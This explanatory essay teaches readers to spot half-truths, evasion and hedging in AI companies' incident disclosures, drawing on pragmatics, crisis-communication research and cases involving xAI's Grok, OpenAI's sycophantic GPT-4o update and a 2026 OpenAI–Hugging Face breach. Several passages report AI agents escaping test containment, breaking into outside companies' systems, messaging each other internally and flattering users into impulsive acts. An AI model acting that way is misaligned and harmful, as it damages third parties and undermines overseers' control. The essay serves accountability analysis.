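# How to read an AI company's incident disclosure for evasion and half-truths

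## What is an incident disclosure, and how can a true one mislead?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its operators set. Examples include a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to a patient and a software agent getting out of its test environment. An incident disclosure is any account of such an event by an organisation involved in it, usually the company that built or ran the system. At first, outsiders seldom have any other source, because the logs, the model and the staff who watched it are inside the company.

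Disclosures take four main forms, each with its own readers. The simplest is a voluntary post on the company's website or social media accounts. The company chooses the date, length and wording, and writes for customers, investors and journalists. Most of the public learns about the post only through news stories. A technical report is longer, and its main readers are security engineers, academics and rival developers, who can check the details against their own experience. A conference talk is given to practitioners, and everyone else relies on attendees' notes. A report to a regulator goes to officials, who can usually ask follow-up questions, and the public may never see it. A company can tell these audiences different amounts without contradicting itself, so it helps to compare the versions.

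OpenAI used three of these forms within six weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had caused it during a test of their cyber capabilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). By 29 July it had added that other services were also affected (Moon, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). On 5 August it gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and Willison reconstructed the timeline from the video (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). By 26 August OpenAI had published a technical report (Washenko, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The report also covered earlier incidents,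 including agents that had begun messaging one another through an internal system in May, an outage that agents caused in early July, and activity aimed at OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI called the whole affair a "warning shot", a phrase that Muncaster used in the headline of *OpenAI* (2026).

### One event, five statements

An invented case helps keep the terms apart. A company called Ferrow sells an AI agent that manages the appointment books of forty clinics. On 3 March the agent deletes records at twelve of them. Ferrow recovers the records of nine clinics but permanently loses those of the other three. By 4 March its engineers have examined only one clinic, Northgate. By 10 March they know all of this.

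| Term | What Ferrow says | What Ferrow knows |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The agent deleted records at one clinic and no other." | All twelve |
| Half-truth | "The agent deleted records at our Northgate clinic. We restored them within four hours." | All twelve |
| Pure omission | Nothing about deleted records, in any statement | All twelve |
| Evasion | Asked how many clinics lost records: "Patient data is our highest priority, and we have tightened the agent's permissions." | All twelve |
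| Honest incompleteness | "The agent deleted records at our Northgate clinic. We have not yet checked the other thirty-nine and will publish a count by 11 March." | Northgate only |

The half-truth and the honest preliminary statement open with the same sentence, so nobody could tell them apart from that sentence alone. They differ in what Ferrow knew when it wrote them and in whether it said what it did not yet know. An honest preliminary statement can also become misleading if it is not updated. If Ferrow leaves its 4 March statement online after 10 March and never adds the count, someone who reads it in April will get the same false picture that the half-truth would have given.

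The difference between silence and a half-truth matters in court, because a company that has begun to speak about a subject may have a duty to tell its audience the rest. A press officer who has heard only about Northgate can write a half-truth in good faith. But if the writer knows about the other eleven clinics and chooses the Northgate sentence to hide them, the half-truth is a palter, which is a true statement used deliberately to create a false impression. A palter can also be an evasion, as it would have been if Ferrow had answered the question about the number of clinics with "We restored Northgate's records within four hours."

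Philosophers mostly define lying narrowly. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. This excludes sincere mistakes, because the speaker believes them, and silence, because it contains no statement. It also excludes paltering, which is misleading someone with a truthful statement. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

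Some writers define lying more broadly. A few count any deliberate deception, even by silence, and others include a true statement meant to lead the hearer to a conclusion the speaker believes is false. The choice of definition matters little to Ferrow's customers, who end up with the same wrong belief either way. It matters more to Ferrow, because "Nothing we published was false" clears the company of lying only on the traditional definition. That definition also assumes a single mind that knows, believes and intends. In a company, the engineer may know the facts, the lawyer may edit the statement and the press officer may sign it, and each can be sincere about their own part.

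### Why readers infer more than they read

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how true words can lead a hearer to a false conclusion. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he distinguished what a speaker says from what the speaker suggests by saying it, and called the second an implicature. In his example, someone asks how a friend is doing in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The reply doesn't say the friend is dishonest, but the hearer will wonder whether he is.

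Grice explained such inferences by a cooperative principle, which says that people in conversation expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the talk requires. He sorted these expectations into four categories. Under Quantity, speakers should say as much as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe is false or lack the evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

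Readers of the Northgate half-truth conclude, mostly without noticing, that only one clinic was affected, because Ferrow named only one. They are assuming that Ferrow knows how many clinics were affected and that it would include the number in a proper account of what went wrong. In the honest statement of 4 March, Ferrow removes the first assumption by telling readers that it has not checked the other clinics. In the half-truth, the second assumption is false, and readers get no sign of it.

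Grice also listed ways a speaker can fail a maxim, and several fit incident disclosures closely. A speaker may violate a maxim quietly, as in a half-truth, and so be, in Grice's phrase, "liable to mislead". A speaker may opt out by openly declining to say more. If Ferrow writes that it will not name the clinics while the police investigate, readers go without a fact but gain no false belief. Two maxims may clash, as in an honest preliminary statement, when a speaker cannot be as informative as the occasion demands without asserting things for which the evidence is still missing. Grice also worried that hearers may suppose surplus detail has some particular point. Four paragraphs on Ferrow's backup system would lead many readers to think that the backups had worked.

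A company that publishes a post benefits from people's conversational habits even if it has a lawsuit in view and isn't trying to cooperate with its readers. Grice saw a version of this difficulty when he considered treating the maxims as a kind of contract between speakers. He gave the idea up partly because it fitted quarrels and letter writing so badly, but he also observed that people learn to follow the maxims in childhood and that it takes effort to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of implicature, later theorists have revised Grice's principles or, in relevance theory, replaced them with a single principle of efficient communication. On either approach, readers would still infer "only Northgate" from "Northgate".

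Steven McCornack, a communication researcher, applied Grice's scheme to deception. In his 1992 information manipulation theory, a speaker misleads by covertly breaking one or more of the four expectations while the listener assumes they still hold. Ferrow can manipulate quantity by leaving out eleven clinics, or quality by denying that they exist. It can manipulate relation by answering a question about numbers with a remark about permissions. It can manipulate manner by writing "certain sites experienced a temporary data availability issue", so that a customer cannot tell which sites, how many, or whether "temporary" covers the three clinics whose records are gone. Real messages often combine these, and a message can deceive even when every statement in it is true.

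Critics complained that McCornack had described the finished message without explaining how a speaker arrives at it, and a second version of the theory tries to explain this. *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (Morrison et al., 2026) is the first formal test of that version, with data from two institutions. Within deceptive messages, falsehoods were more frequent than obscurity, and obscurity was more frequent than irrelevance. Speakers were more likely to falsify information that was more awkward in its context. The ranking does not include quantity, so it doesn't show how often deceivers leave things out. Corporate statements probably follow a different order, because lawyers read them before publication and an outright falsehood is the easiest thing for an opponent to prove later.

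### The paltering experiments

The best evidence on how people judge true but misleading statements comes from *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016), which reports two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation. In one experiment, 550 people online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, to a buyer who asks whether it has ever had problems. One group could answer with the truth or a flat lie. The other could answer with the truth or a palter, a true but misleading statement, which in this case was that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble in last week's freezing weather. The researchers set the chance of a sale at 30% for the truth, 60% for the palter and 80% for the lie. Of the people who could palter, 71% did, while 55% of those who could lie did. People were more willing to mislead the buyer with true statements,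 even though a lie was more likely to sell the car.

Palters also worked in an experiment where eighty students each played a landowner and met face to face with a buyer whom the researchers had coached. The land was worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one, and the sellers asked what the buyer had in mind. Every buyer was planning commercial development, but some admitted it, some lied, and some paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie. When the sellers then learned the real plan, they rated the truthful buyers' honesty at 5.99 out of 7, the palterers' at 2.98 and the liars' at 2.32. The differences between the palter and the lie were not statistically significant for either the prices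 or the honesty ratings.

Speakers judged themselves less harshly than their listeners did. In another car-sale experiment, with 258 participants, those who imagined sending the palter rated themselves 3.42 out of 7 on a scale that combined honesty, trustworthiness and lack of deceit, while those who imagined receiving it rated the seller 2.49. The wording may have widened the gap, since the researchers told recipients that the seller had knowingly withheld the facts while creating the opposite impression. In a live version, 98 pairs bargained by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, and their counterparts, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8.

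Buyers instructed to be honest also rated themselves higher than their counterparts rated them, at 6.1 against 4.6, so paltering explains at most part of that large gap. The additional gap in the paltering group was not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and a fifth of the buyers in the honest group paltered anyway, which blurs the comparison further. The experiments therefore give firm evidence that targets who discover a palter resent it about as much as a lie, but weaker evidence that palterers are unusually blind to this.

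In the last experiment, which is relevant to press questions, all 255 participants imagined themselves as the seller. They rated their own palter more harshly when the buyer had asked directly about engine problems (2.74) than when the buyer had only voiced an assumption (3.41). Rogers and colleagues attribute this harsher view to the targets of paltering in their abstract, although all the ratings came from participants in the seller's role. A direct question therefore seems to make a misleading answer less comfortable to give. The experiment did not measure whether it also makes the audience angrier.

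One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in May 2025 after accusations of data fraud (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her co-authors explain where their data came from, three of the four say that she helped collect data for one pilot study and for none of the six experiments, and the fourth does not know. The pilot study was a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright. Those two percentages are best left aside, but the experimental results do not depend on them.

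### What a company gains by telling less

A company disclosing an incident has several motives for saying less than it knows, and some of them are respectable. The most obvious is liability. Any fact the company admits may turn up in a lawsuit, so its lawyers will prefer sentences that are accurate and narrow. The company also has a reputation to protect, since customers can leave and investors can sell.

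A company can have legitimate reasons to leave details out of a disclosure. Describing a flaw before anyone has repaired it also tells attackers about it, and the flaw may be in someone else's product, as one was in the Hugging Face case. A full explanation of why a model misbehaved could also reveal trade secrets about how the company trained or tested it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company left something out for these reasons or to avoid embarrassment. The company can ease that doubt by stating what kind of information it is withholding and why, which Grice called "opting out".

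AI developers have a further motive that few other industries share. When a model breaks out of its test environment, the incident embarrasses the people in charge of the controls, but it also advertises the model. In the introduction to its technical report, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". That description may be accurate, but a company selling AI would also be glad to see it quoted. The publicity gives a developer reason to share more detail about what the model managed to do than about why nobody stopped it sooner.

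Companies also have reasons not to mislead. Other parties may hold part of the evidence, as Hugging Face did when it reported the intrusion before OpenAI had said anything. A company caught misleading can also expect to lose trust, as the palterers did in the experiments. But Rogers and colleagues always revealed the deception in those experiments, and they left open how often palters are discovered in ordinary life. A company that holds all the logs can estimate its chance of being caught much better than its readers can.

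## What defences do organisations use when they are blamed?

The communication researcher William Benoit compiled the standard list of ways a company can account for its part in an incident. In *Image Repair Discourse and Crisis Communication* (1997), he explained that an accusation threatens a company's reputation only if an audience believes that the company is responsible for an act and that the act is offensive. People can hold a company responsible for something it ordered, encouraged or merely permitted, so Ferrow can still be blamed even though nobody there told its booking agent to delete records.

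A company can dispute its role in an act by denying the act or evading responsibility for it. It can try to make the act seem less offensive by playing down the harm or promising a remedy. It can also admit fault and ask for forgiveness, which Benoit calls mortification. These five strategies have fourteen variants, and the table gives a sentence that Ferrow might publish for each.

| Strategy | Variant | What the company argues | What Ferrow might say |
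|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Simple denial | It did not happen, or we did not do it | "Our agent has never deleted a clinic's records." |
| Denial | Shifting the blame | Someone else did it | "The clinics' database supplier caused the deletions." |
| Evasion of responsibility | Provocation | We were reacting to someone else's wrong | "The agent cleared entries only after a prankster flooded it with fake bookings." |
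| Evasion of responsibility | Defeasibility | We lacked the information or the control | "Nobody could have predicted that the agent would behave this way." |
| Evasion of responsibility | Accident | It was a mishap | "The agent inadvertently removed some records during an update." |
| Evasion of responsibility | Good intentions | We meant well | "We gave the agent this access so that patients would wait less." |
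| Reducing offensiveness | Bolstering | Look at our good qualities | "Ferrow has a long record of protecting patient data." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Minimisation | The harm was small | "Twenty-eight of our forty clinics lost nothing." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Differentiation | It was not the worse thing it resembles | "This was a scheduling error and not a data breach." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Transcendence | Something more important is at stake | "Automated booking gives nurses more time with patients." |
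| Reducing offensiveness | Attacking the accuser | Our critic is not credible | "The consultant who raised this works for a competitor." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Compensation | We will make it up to the victims | "The twelve clinics will pay no fees for six months." |
| Corrective action | (none) | We will repair the damage or prevent a repeat | "A person must now approve every deletion." |
| Mortification | (none) | We did wrong and ask forgiveness | "We should have tested this, and we apologise." |

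Companies usually combine several of these. When California accused the retailer Sears of car repair fraud, its chairman called the mistakes "inadvertent" and also described the unneeded repairs as preventive maintenance, which is differentiation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon tried to blame the ship's captain. Benoit objected that Exxon had hired the captain and given him command, so it would share responsibility even if he was at fault. The same objection applies to an AI company that blames its model, because the company trained the model and decided what it could access.

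Benoit also advises practitioners that a company need not answer every charge, since it can redefine the accusation or draw attention to another issue. Readers can catch this by writing down the accusation before they open the statement. He also suggests ranking the audiences and stressing different points to each, but warns that contradictory messages are risky.

### Why a company prefers to have had an accident

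W. Timothy Coombs, another communication researcher, tried to work out which defence suits which situation, a question Benoit's list does not cover. He set out his answer, situational crisis communication theory, in detail in 2007. He started from attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people assign causes to events. After a sudden bad event, people look for someone to hold responsible, and the more responsibility they assign to a company, the angrier they become and the lower their opinion of it falls. Coombs sorted crises into three groups by how much the public tends to blame the company.

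| Type of crisis | Examples | Blame the public assigns | Response Coombs advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, false rumour, tampering by an outsider | Very little | Inform and reassure the people affected; deny a false rumour |
| Accidental | Equipment failure, product recall after a technical fault | Some | Deny intent or control, or argue that the damage was limited |
| Preventable | Human error, law-breaking, knowingly putting people at risk | A great deal | Compensate victims and apologise in full |

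In all three types of crisis, the company should first tell people how to protect themselves. If it has had a similar crisis before, or has treated people badly, Coombs advises it to handle an accident as though it had been preventable. This gives companies a reason to call an incident "isolated".

A company benefits if the public sees a preventable incident as an accident. It faces less anger and can get by with a cheaper response, without compensation or an apology that may invite lawsuits. Coombs's research suggests that after an accident, a full apology protects a reputation no better than an excuse with information and concern for the victims. An apology that seems out of proportion can make people suspect that the crisis was worse than they had thought.

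Whether an incident looks accidental or preventable often depends on which details the company discloses. Coombs counts an accident caused by a technical error as accidental and one caused by human error as preventable. Most AI incidents involve both kinds of error. Ferrow could write that its agent mistook old records for duplicates, or that an engineer had let the agent delete records without approval and nobody had tested what it would do. Both accounts could be true, but a reader who sees only the first will think of a technical fault.

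AI companies may have a further reason to blame the technology. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), in the *Journal of Marketing*, hypothesises that consumers respond less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human one. If that is right, blaming the model is a better defence than blaming an employee, even though employees chose the model's training and permissions.

### xAI's statement on Grok, line by line

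On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on the social network X. Users had asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI posted an explanation, which VentureBeat reprinted. The table goes through its main claims in order. Here, "prompt" means the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it.

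| What xAI wrote | Defence | What readers still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| An "unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning | Defeasibility, with a hint of shifting the blame | Who made it |
| The change directed Grok to give a specific response "on a political topic" | Minimisation | Which topic, and what the instruction was |
| The change violated the company's "internal policies and core values" | Bolstering, and shifting the blame | Which policies |
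| xAI had conducted "a thorough investigation" | Bolstering | What the investigation had found |
| xAI would publish Grok's prompts and invite comments | Corrective action | Whether the published prompts would always match those in use |
| Someone had circumvented the review process, and xAI would add checks | Defeasibility, then corrective action | How a single change could get past review |
| A team would monitor Grok's answers day and night | Corrective action | What monitoring there had been before |

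The phrase "was made" doesn't identify who changed the prompt. Readers can infer that the person probably worked at xAI, but only from a later line in which the company promises to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The word "unauthorized" makes the event sound like tampering by outsiders, which Coombs places among the crises where the company is itself a victim. If an employee changed the prompt, however, xAI was in the same position as Exxon with its captain, since it had hired the person and built the review process that failed.

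xAI did not apologise. It also left out its own recent history. In February 2025 Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A reader who knew about February would have been less inclined to treat the May incident as a freak event. The most useful item in the statement is the promise to publish the prompts, because outsiders could check whether xAI kept it.

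Journalists also quoted replies in which Grok blamed a "rogue employee". Those replies are not evidence of what happened inside the company, because a chatbot can generate a plausible story from news coverage and its own prompt without access to personnel records.

After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI this time used mortification and apologised. It also called the event an isolated incident and blamed a faulty prompt rather than the underlying language model, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It was the third time in six months that xAI had blamed a bad change to Grok's instructions for its conduct. The company said it had removed the offending code and restructured the system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

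### OpenAI's two accounts of a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. The company published an explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May, so readers can see what the first one lacked.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* opens with corrective action, announcing that the company had withdrawn the update. OpenAI then appeals to good intentions, saying it had wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive. It confesses that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and later that it "fell short", but it does not apologise. It pleads accident when it remarks that desirable qualities can have "unintended side effects". The observation that no single personality can suit 500 million weekly users is defeasibility, because it presents the fault as something nobody could fully control. It is arguably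 bolstering too, since it reminds readers how popular the product is. The post ends with planned fixes and thanks to critics.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said that its automated tests had looked good and a small trial with users had gone well, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and launched the update anyway, a decision it now called "the wrong call". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no test for it in its launch process.

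These facts move the incident into Coombs's preventable group. Someone who read only the April post would picture a well-meant adjustment with an unexpected side effect, but in the May account, people received a warning and overrode it. The May post also offers defeasibility defences, all of which may be true. OpenAI stressed that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, described the testers' concerns as subjective, and added that people had been less likely to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier.

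It is harder to decide whether the April post was a half-truth. The people who approved the launch knew about the testers' doubts, but neither post shows whether the people who wrote the April post did. OpenAI also supplied the missing facts itself within three days, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to hide them. Willison (2025), who had called the April post "relatively thin", compared the May one to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

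### Which defences work?

Benoit recommends that a company at fault say so at once, partly because admitting fault is right and partly because a false denial can do great damage if the truth comes out. But he based this on case studies, which cannot show what would have happened if the company had said something else. Experiments can test different responses, but the two that compare the whole range of strategies seem to disagree.

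*Prescribing versus describing* (Dardis and Haigh, 2009) was the first experiment to test all five strategies against each other in a single crisis, a case of product harm. Consumers thought better of the company when it reduced the offensiveness of the event than when it used any of the other four strategies, including corrective action and mortification. *No Excuses*, a more recent study by Bagley, Stein and colleagues, randomly assigned 534 people to fourteen groups, one for each variant of the five strategies. Mortification and corrective action worked better than the other strategies in nearly all comparisons, and the researchers concluded that audiences easily recognise attempts to justify, minimise or deflect blame as weaker.

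Much of the conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. Dardis and Haigh measured the company's reputation. Bagley and colleagues measured how strong an apology the statement seemed to be, using subscales such as sincerity and rectification. Unsurprisingly, apologies and promises to fix things score well on that measure. People could recognise a statement as a poor apology and still think better of the company because the harm now sounds small.

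Some categories are also broader than others. "Reducing offensiveness" includes both paying the victims and attacking the critics, so a good result for the whole category doesn't show that playing down the harm works. Bagley and colleagues tested the variants separately, but that left only about thirty-eight people per group.

A more serious difficulty is that an experiment may stop before anyone finds out whether the statement was true. Coombs's *State of Crisis Communication* makes this point about denial. Studies that compare denial with a response centred on the victims can find that denial protects a reputation better, because a company with no connection to a crisis bears no responsibility for it. But if the company is later found even slightly responsible, its denial makes the damage worse, which some researchers call a double crisis. Coombs therefore thinks the comparison is a false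 choice, since a manager who knows that the company is responsible should not consider denial at all.

Minimisation carries a similar risk. A company that says few people were harmed may get favourable responses in a survey taken soon afterwards, but be judged badly when someone publishes the full count.

The evidence for any simple rule about which defence to use is weak. *Repairing an organization's image in times of crises*, a meta-analysis of image repair studies, still treats which strategy to use when as unresolved. Tests of Coombs's theory have found only limited benefits for reputation, and Coombs has since called for research into other outcomes. There is less evidence on AI. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, the companies' responses and the press coverage, and found that several of the familiar strategies can also be effective after AI failures.

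### Confessing before someone else tells

The timing of a disclosure also affects how people receive it. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when the defence reveals a weakness in its own case before the prosecution can. Companies can use the same tactic. Coombs regards it as one of the best-supported findings in crisis communication that a company suffers less damage if it reports a crisis before the press does.

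*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) examines how the content of a confession affects trust. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian, a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a prohibited source. Students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 on a nine-point scale when an oversight committee revealed the donation, and at 4.75 when Brian revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.63 if Brian also explained why he was confessing, and to 5.73 if he described how his team had discovered the problem. Neither addition gave readers any substantial new fact about the donation.

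The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others, for a total of 1,573 students. Both additions still made the wrongdoer seem modestly more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert. The participants were judging an individual, a politician or a doctor, so the size of the effect for a company is uncertain. The result is still directly relevant to AI disclosures, because the text about how Brian's team found the problem mentioned an "extensive investigation", which is close to xAI's "thorough investigation". A phrase like that can raise trust even when the company reports none of the investigation's findings.

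The benefit of stealing thunder also depends on the audience. *Weathering the crisis* (Lee, 2016) found that the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them, and that the effect vanished when they were. People who already felt attached to the brand responded more warmly to the confession. A reader who knows the tactic may therefore be less easily swayed by it, but can also become too suspicious. Whatever its motive, a company that reports its own incident early still lets the public learn of it sooner.

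### Does a confession advertise the product?

When OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, several critics accused it of using the failure to show off what the models could do.

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected critics' objections. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and said that the real story was reckless testing with poor containment and too little monitoring. Heather Ceylan, the chief information security officer of the software company Box, thought the story was a little too clean because both companies came out of it looking good. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected to the idea that a model had "gone rogue" because it shifts the blame from the people who ran the experiment to the model they were testing. In Benoit's terms, the critics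 were accusing OpenAI of bolstering its image and shifting the blame, and of using its own product to do both.

Some of the facts count in OpenAI's favour. Hugging Face had described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous AI agent from beginning to end before it knew whose agent it was, so OpenAI did not invent that impressive detail. Leaving it out would have been a serious fault, because other companies needed to know what such a model could do. OpenAI also disclosed that it had instructed the model to behave like an attacker, which is hard to reconcile with a story about a machine that rebelled.

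The publicity may not be good for business either. Klingebiel thinks technology executives bring public hostility on themselves when they keep calling their products dangerous and powerful. Straight Arrow also reported that, in the week of the announcement, two US lawmakers proposed requiring the companies behind the strongest AI models to keep the ability to shut those models down.

These replies deal well with the suspicion that OpenAI exaggerated, but they don't fully answer Hutchins's complaint that OpenAI was using the break-in for marketing instead of taking responsibility for it. Readers can't tell OpenAI's motive from the wording, since an honest engineer and a clever publicist might choose the same facts.

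### True and false defences look alike

Benoit's categories sort statements by what they do for the speaker's reputation, and he says that for this purpose the audience's perceptions matter more than reality. A true statement and a false one can therefore receive the same label. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its maker correctly denied responsibility for the deaths and blamed an unknown culprit, which counts as denial and shifting the blame. Exxon's chairman praised the company's response to the oil spill as "swift" and "competent", which is bolstering, but newspapers showed that it was neither.

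Minimisation can be just as hard to judge. An Exxon official told National Public Radio that the company had counted 300 dead birds and 70 otters, when Alaska had already retrieved the bodies of tens of thousands of seabirds and hundreds of otters. The official may have reported Exxon's own count accurately, and listeners could discover how misleading it was only because Alaska had also kept a count.

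xAI's "unauthorized modification" would be defeasibility whether an employee had acted alone or on a manager's private instruction. To tell these apart, an outsider would need the record of who changed the prompt, or the testimony of the person who did it.

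## Which phrases let a true sentence leave a false impression?

A reader who cannot inspect a company's records can still test its sentences. One way is to write down the conclusion a sentence suggests and ask whether the sentence could still be true if that conclusion were false. If it could, the reader needs another fact before believing the conclusion. For example, "We have no evidence that anyone misused the records" suggests that nobody did, but it would still be true if a thief had copied the records without leaving a trace.

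The table lists nine such phrases, as Ferrow might use them after its agent deleted records at twelve of the forty clinics. All nine also have innocent uses, and the question in the last column helps readers tell innocent uses from misleading ones.

| Wording | What it asserts | What it suggests | Innocent reason | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We have no evidence that anyone misused the records." | Ferrow has found no sign of misuse | Nobody misused them | Nobody can prove that something never happened | Would misuse have left a trace, and did anyone look? |
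| "No customer data leaked." | Nothing belonging to the clinics leaked | Nobody's data leaked | Ferrow owes its customers an answer first | Does "customer" leave out the patients? |
| "The fault affected a limited number of clinics." | Fewer than all forty | Only a few | Ferrow is still counting | How many, and out of how many? |
| "Your records may have been deleted." | Deletion is possible | They are probably safe | Ferrow cannot tell which clinics lost records | What does Ferrow already know about this clinic? |
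| "An AI agent could delete records by mistake." | The risk exists | It has not happened yet | The warning is older than the incident | Had it happened by the time Ferrow published this? |
| "Permissions were set incorrectly." | The settings were wrong | Nobody in particular was responsible | Naming a junior employee would be unfair | Who set them, and who should have checked? |
| "This was a single incident." | One fault caused all the deletions | One clinic suffered | One repair fixes the fault everywhere | Is Ferrow counting faults, occasions or victims? |
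| "There are no open issues." | Ferrow has repaired every fault it knows of | The harm is over | Clinics want to know if they are still at risk | Do the missing records count as an issue? |
| "Our backups are encrypted", straight after the account of the deletions | Outsiders cannot read the backups | The lost records are safe | Readers often ask about backups | What would the sentence cover if it stood alone? |

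The phrase "no evidence" can mislead readers when a company hasn't searched thoroughly. In late July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its test records and found that its models had broken into three companies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed until that week. A week earlier, all four could have truthfully said they had no evidence of a break-in.

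When a company says it found no sign of something, the statement is more useful if the company also says where it looked. After the July break-in, Hugging Face reported no sign of agents writing to its databases "from the nodes it examined", as Dubach puts it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Readers can infer that the company may not have examined every machine.

Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported access to limited internal datasets. Eleven days later, the company said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, as well as an internal database, passwords and keys, and some of its source code. Dubach thinks the first notice was as definite as it should have been at that stage, but warns that the figure of five is easy to misread. It counts only customer content, so readers would be wrong to take it as the extent of the whole intrusion, just as they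 would have been wrong to take "limited" to mean trivial.

"May" describes what the writer knows, but readers often take it as a statement of the odds. If Ferrow knows by 10 March which twelve clinics lost records, and then writes to those twelve that their records "may have been deleted", it is expressing doubt it doesn't have. "Could" is misleading in a different way, because it implies that the event hasn't happened yet. Companies tend to reuse warnings, so one that was honest when written can be misleading a year later. Readers can check by comparing the date of the warning with the date of the incident.

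### How often companies hedge in breach notices

Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, which gives researchers many comparable disclosures. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) randomly sampled 161 of the notices that Maryland's attorney general had put online for the first half of 2018. In 112 of them (70%), the company used hedges such as "may" or "likely" that obscured whether the recipient was affected. Companies stated clearly that the incident had happened and which data it had compromised in only 22 (14%).

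In 64 notices (40%), the company said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and in 23 (14%) it said it had no evidence that anyone had obtained the data. Nearly half of the statements about misuse also contained a hedge. The financial firm Pershing wrote that it had no evidence that the reader's information had been "or is likely to be misused". A company is unlikely to have evidence of what a thief will do in the future, so the second half of that sentence would be true after almost any breach.

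The notices were also hard to read. The median length was 1,575 words, and 97% scored as difficult or fairly difficult on a standard readability scale. Half required at least a tenth-grade reading level, although writing for the general public should aim for grades seven to nine. People can therefore miss facts that a notice does contain. Maryland required companies to list the types of data exposed, and 94% did, but it did not require the date of the breach, and only 64% gave one. Without that date, people cannot work out how long their data was exposed before they heard about it.

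These figures show that the wording is common, but not how often it was misleading, because Zou and colleagues had the notices and not the companies' investigation files. If a company cannot tell whose records a thief opened, it is right to tell everyone in the database that they "may" be affected. Deadlines also lead companies to hedge. European law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, and Security Boulevard's *Data Breach Notifications* (2019) quotes a specialist who says that finding the full extent of a breach often takes longer than the law allows. The US company Change Healthcare was attacked in February 2024, and the final notification, which confirmed that 192.7 million people were affected, came twenty months later.

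The study also did not test how the wording affects readers. But in earlier research by Zou, people who had read the notice from the credit bureau Equifax complained that "may have been impacted" left them confused about whether they were affected.

Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon (2019), in *An investigation of the impact of data breach severity on the readability*, examined 512 cases from US firms and treated hard-to-follow wording as a possible form of impression management, an effort to control how others see the firm. Dissent (2021), in *The new minimization technique for breach disclosures*, noticed a newer phrase in a notice from a law firm hit by ransomware. The firm offered to help people protect themselves "should they feel it is appropriate to do so", which makes the danger sound as if it depends on how worried each person feels.

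Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found that only 17% of the 2025 notifications with available letters mentioned a specific method of attack. In their 2019 study, Zou and colleagues found a stated cause in 93% of their sample, but they counted causes as broad as "unauthorized access". The 2025 report is not a replication of that study, so the lower figure doesn't prove that notices have become vaguer.

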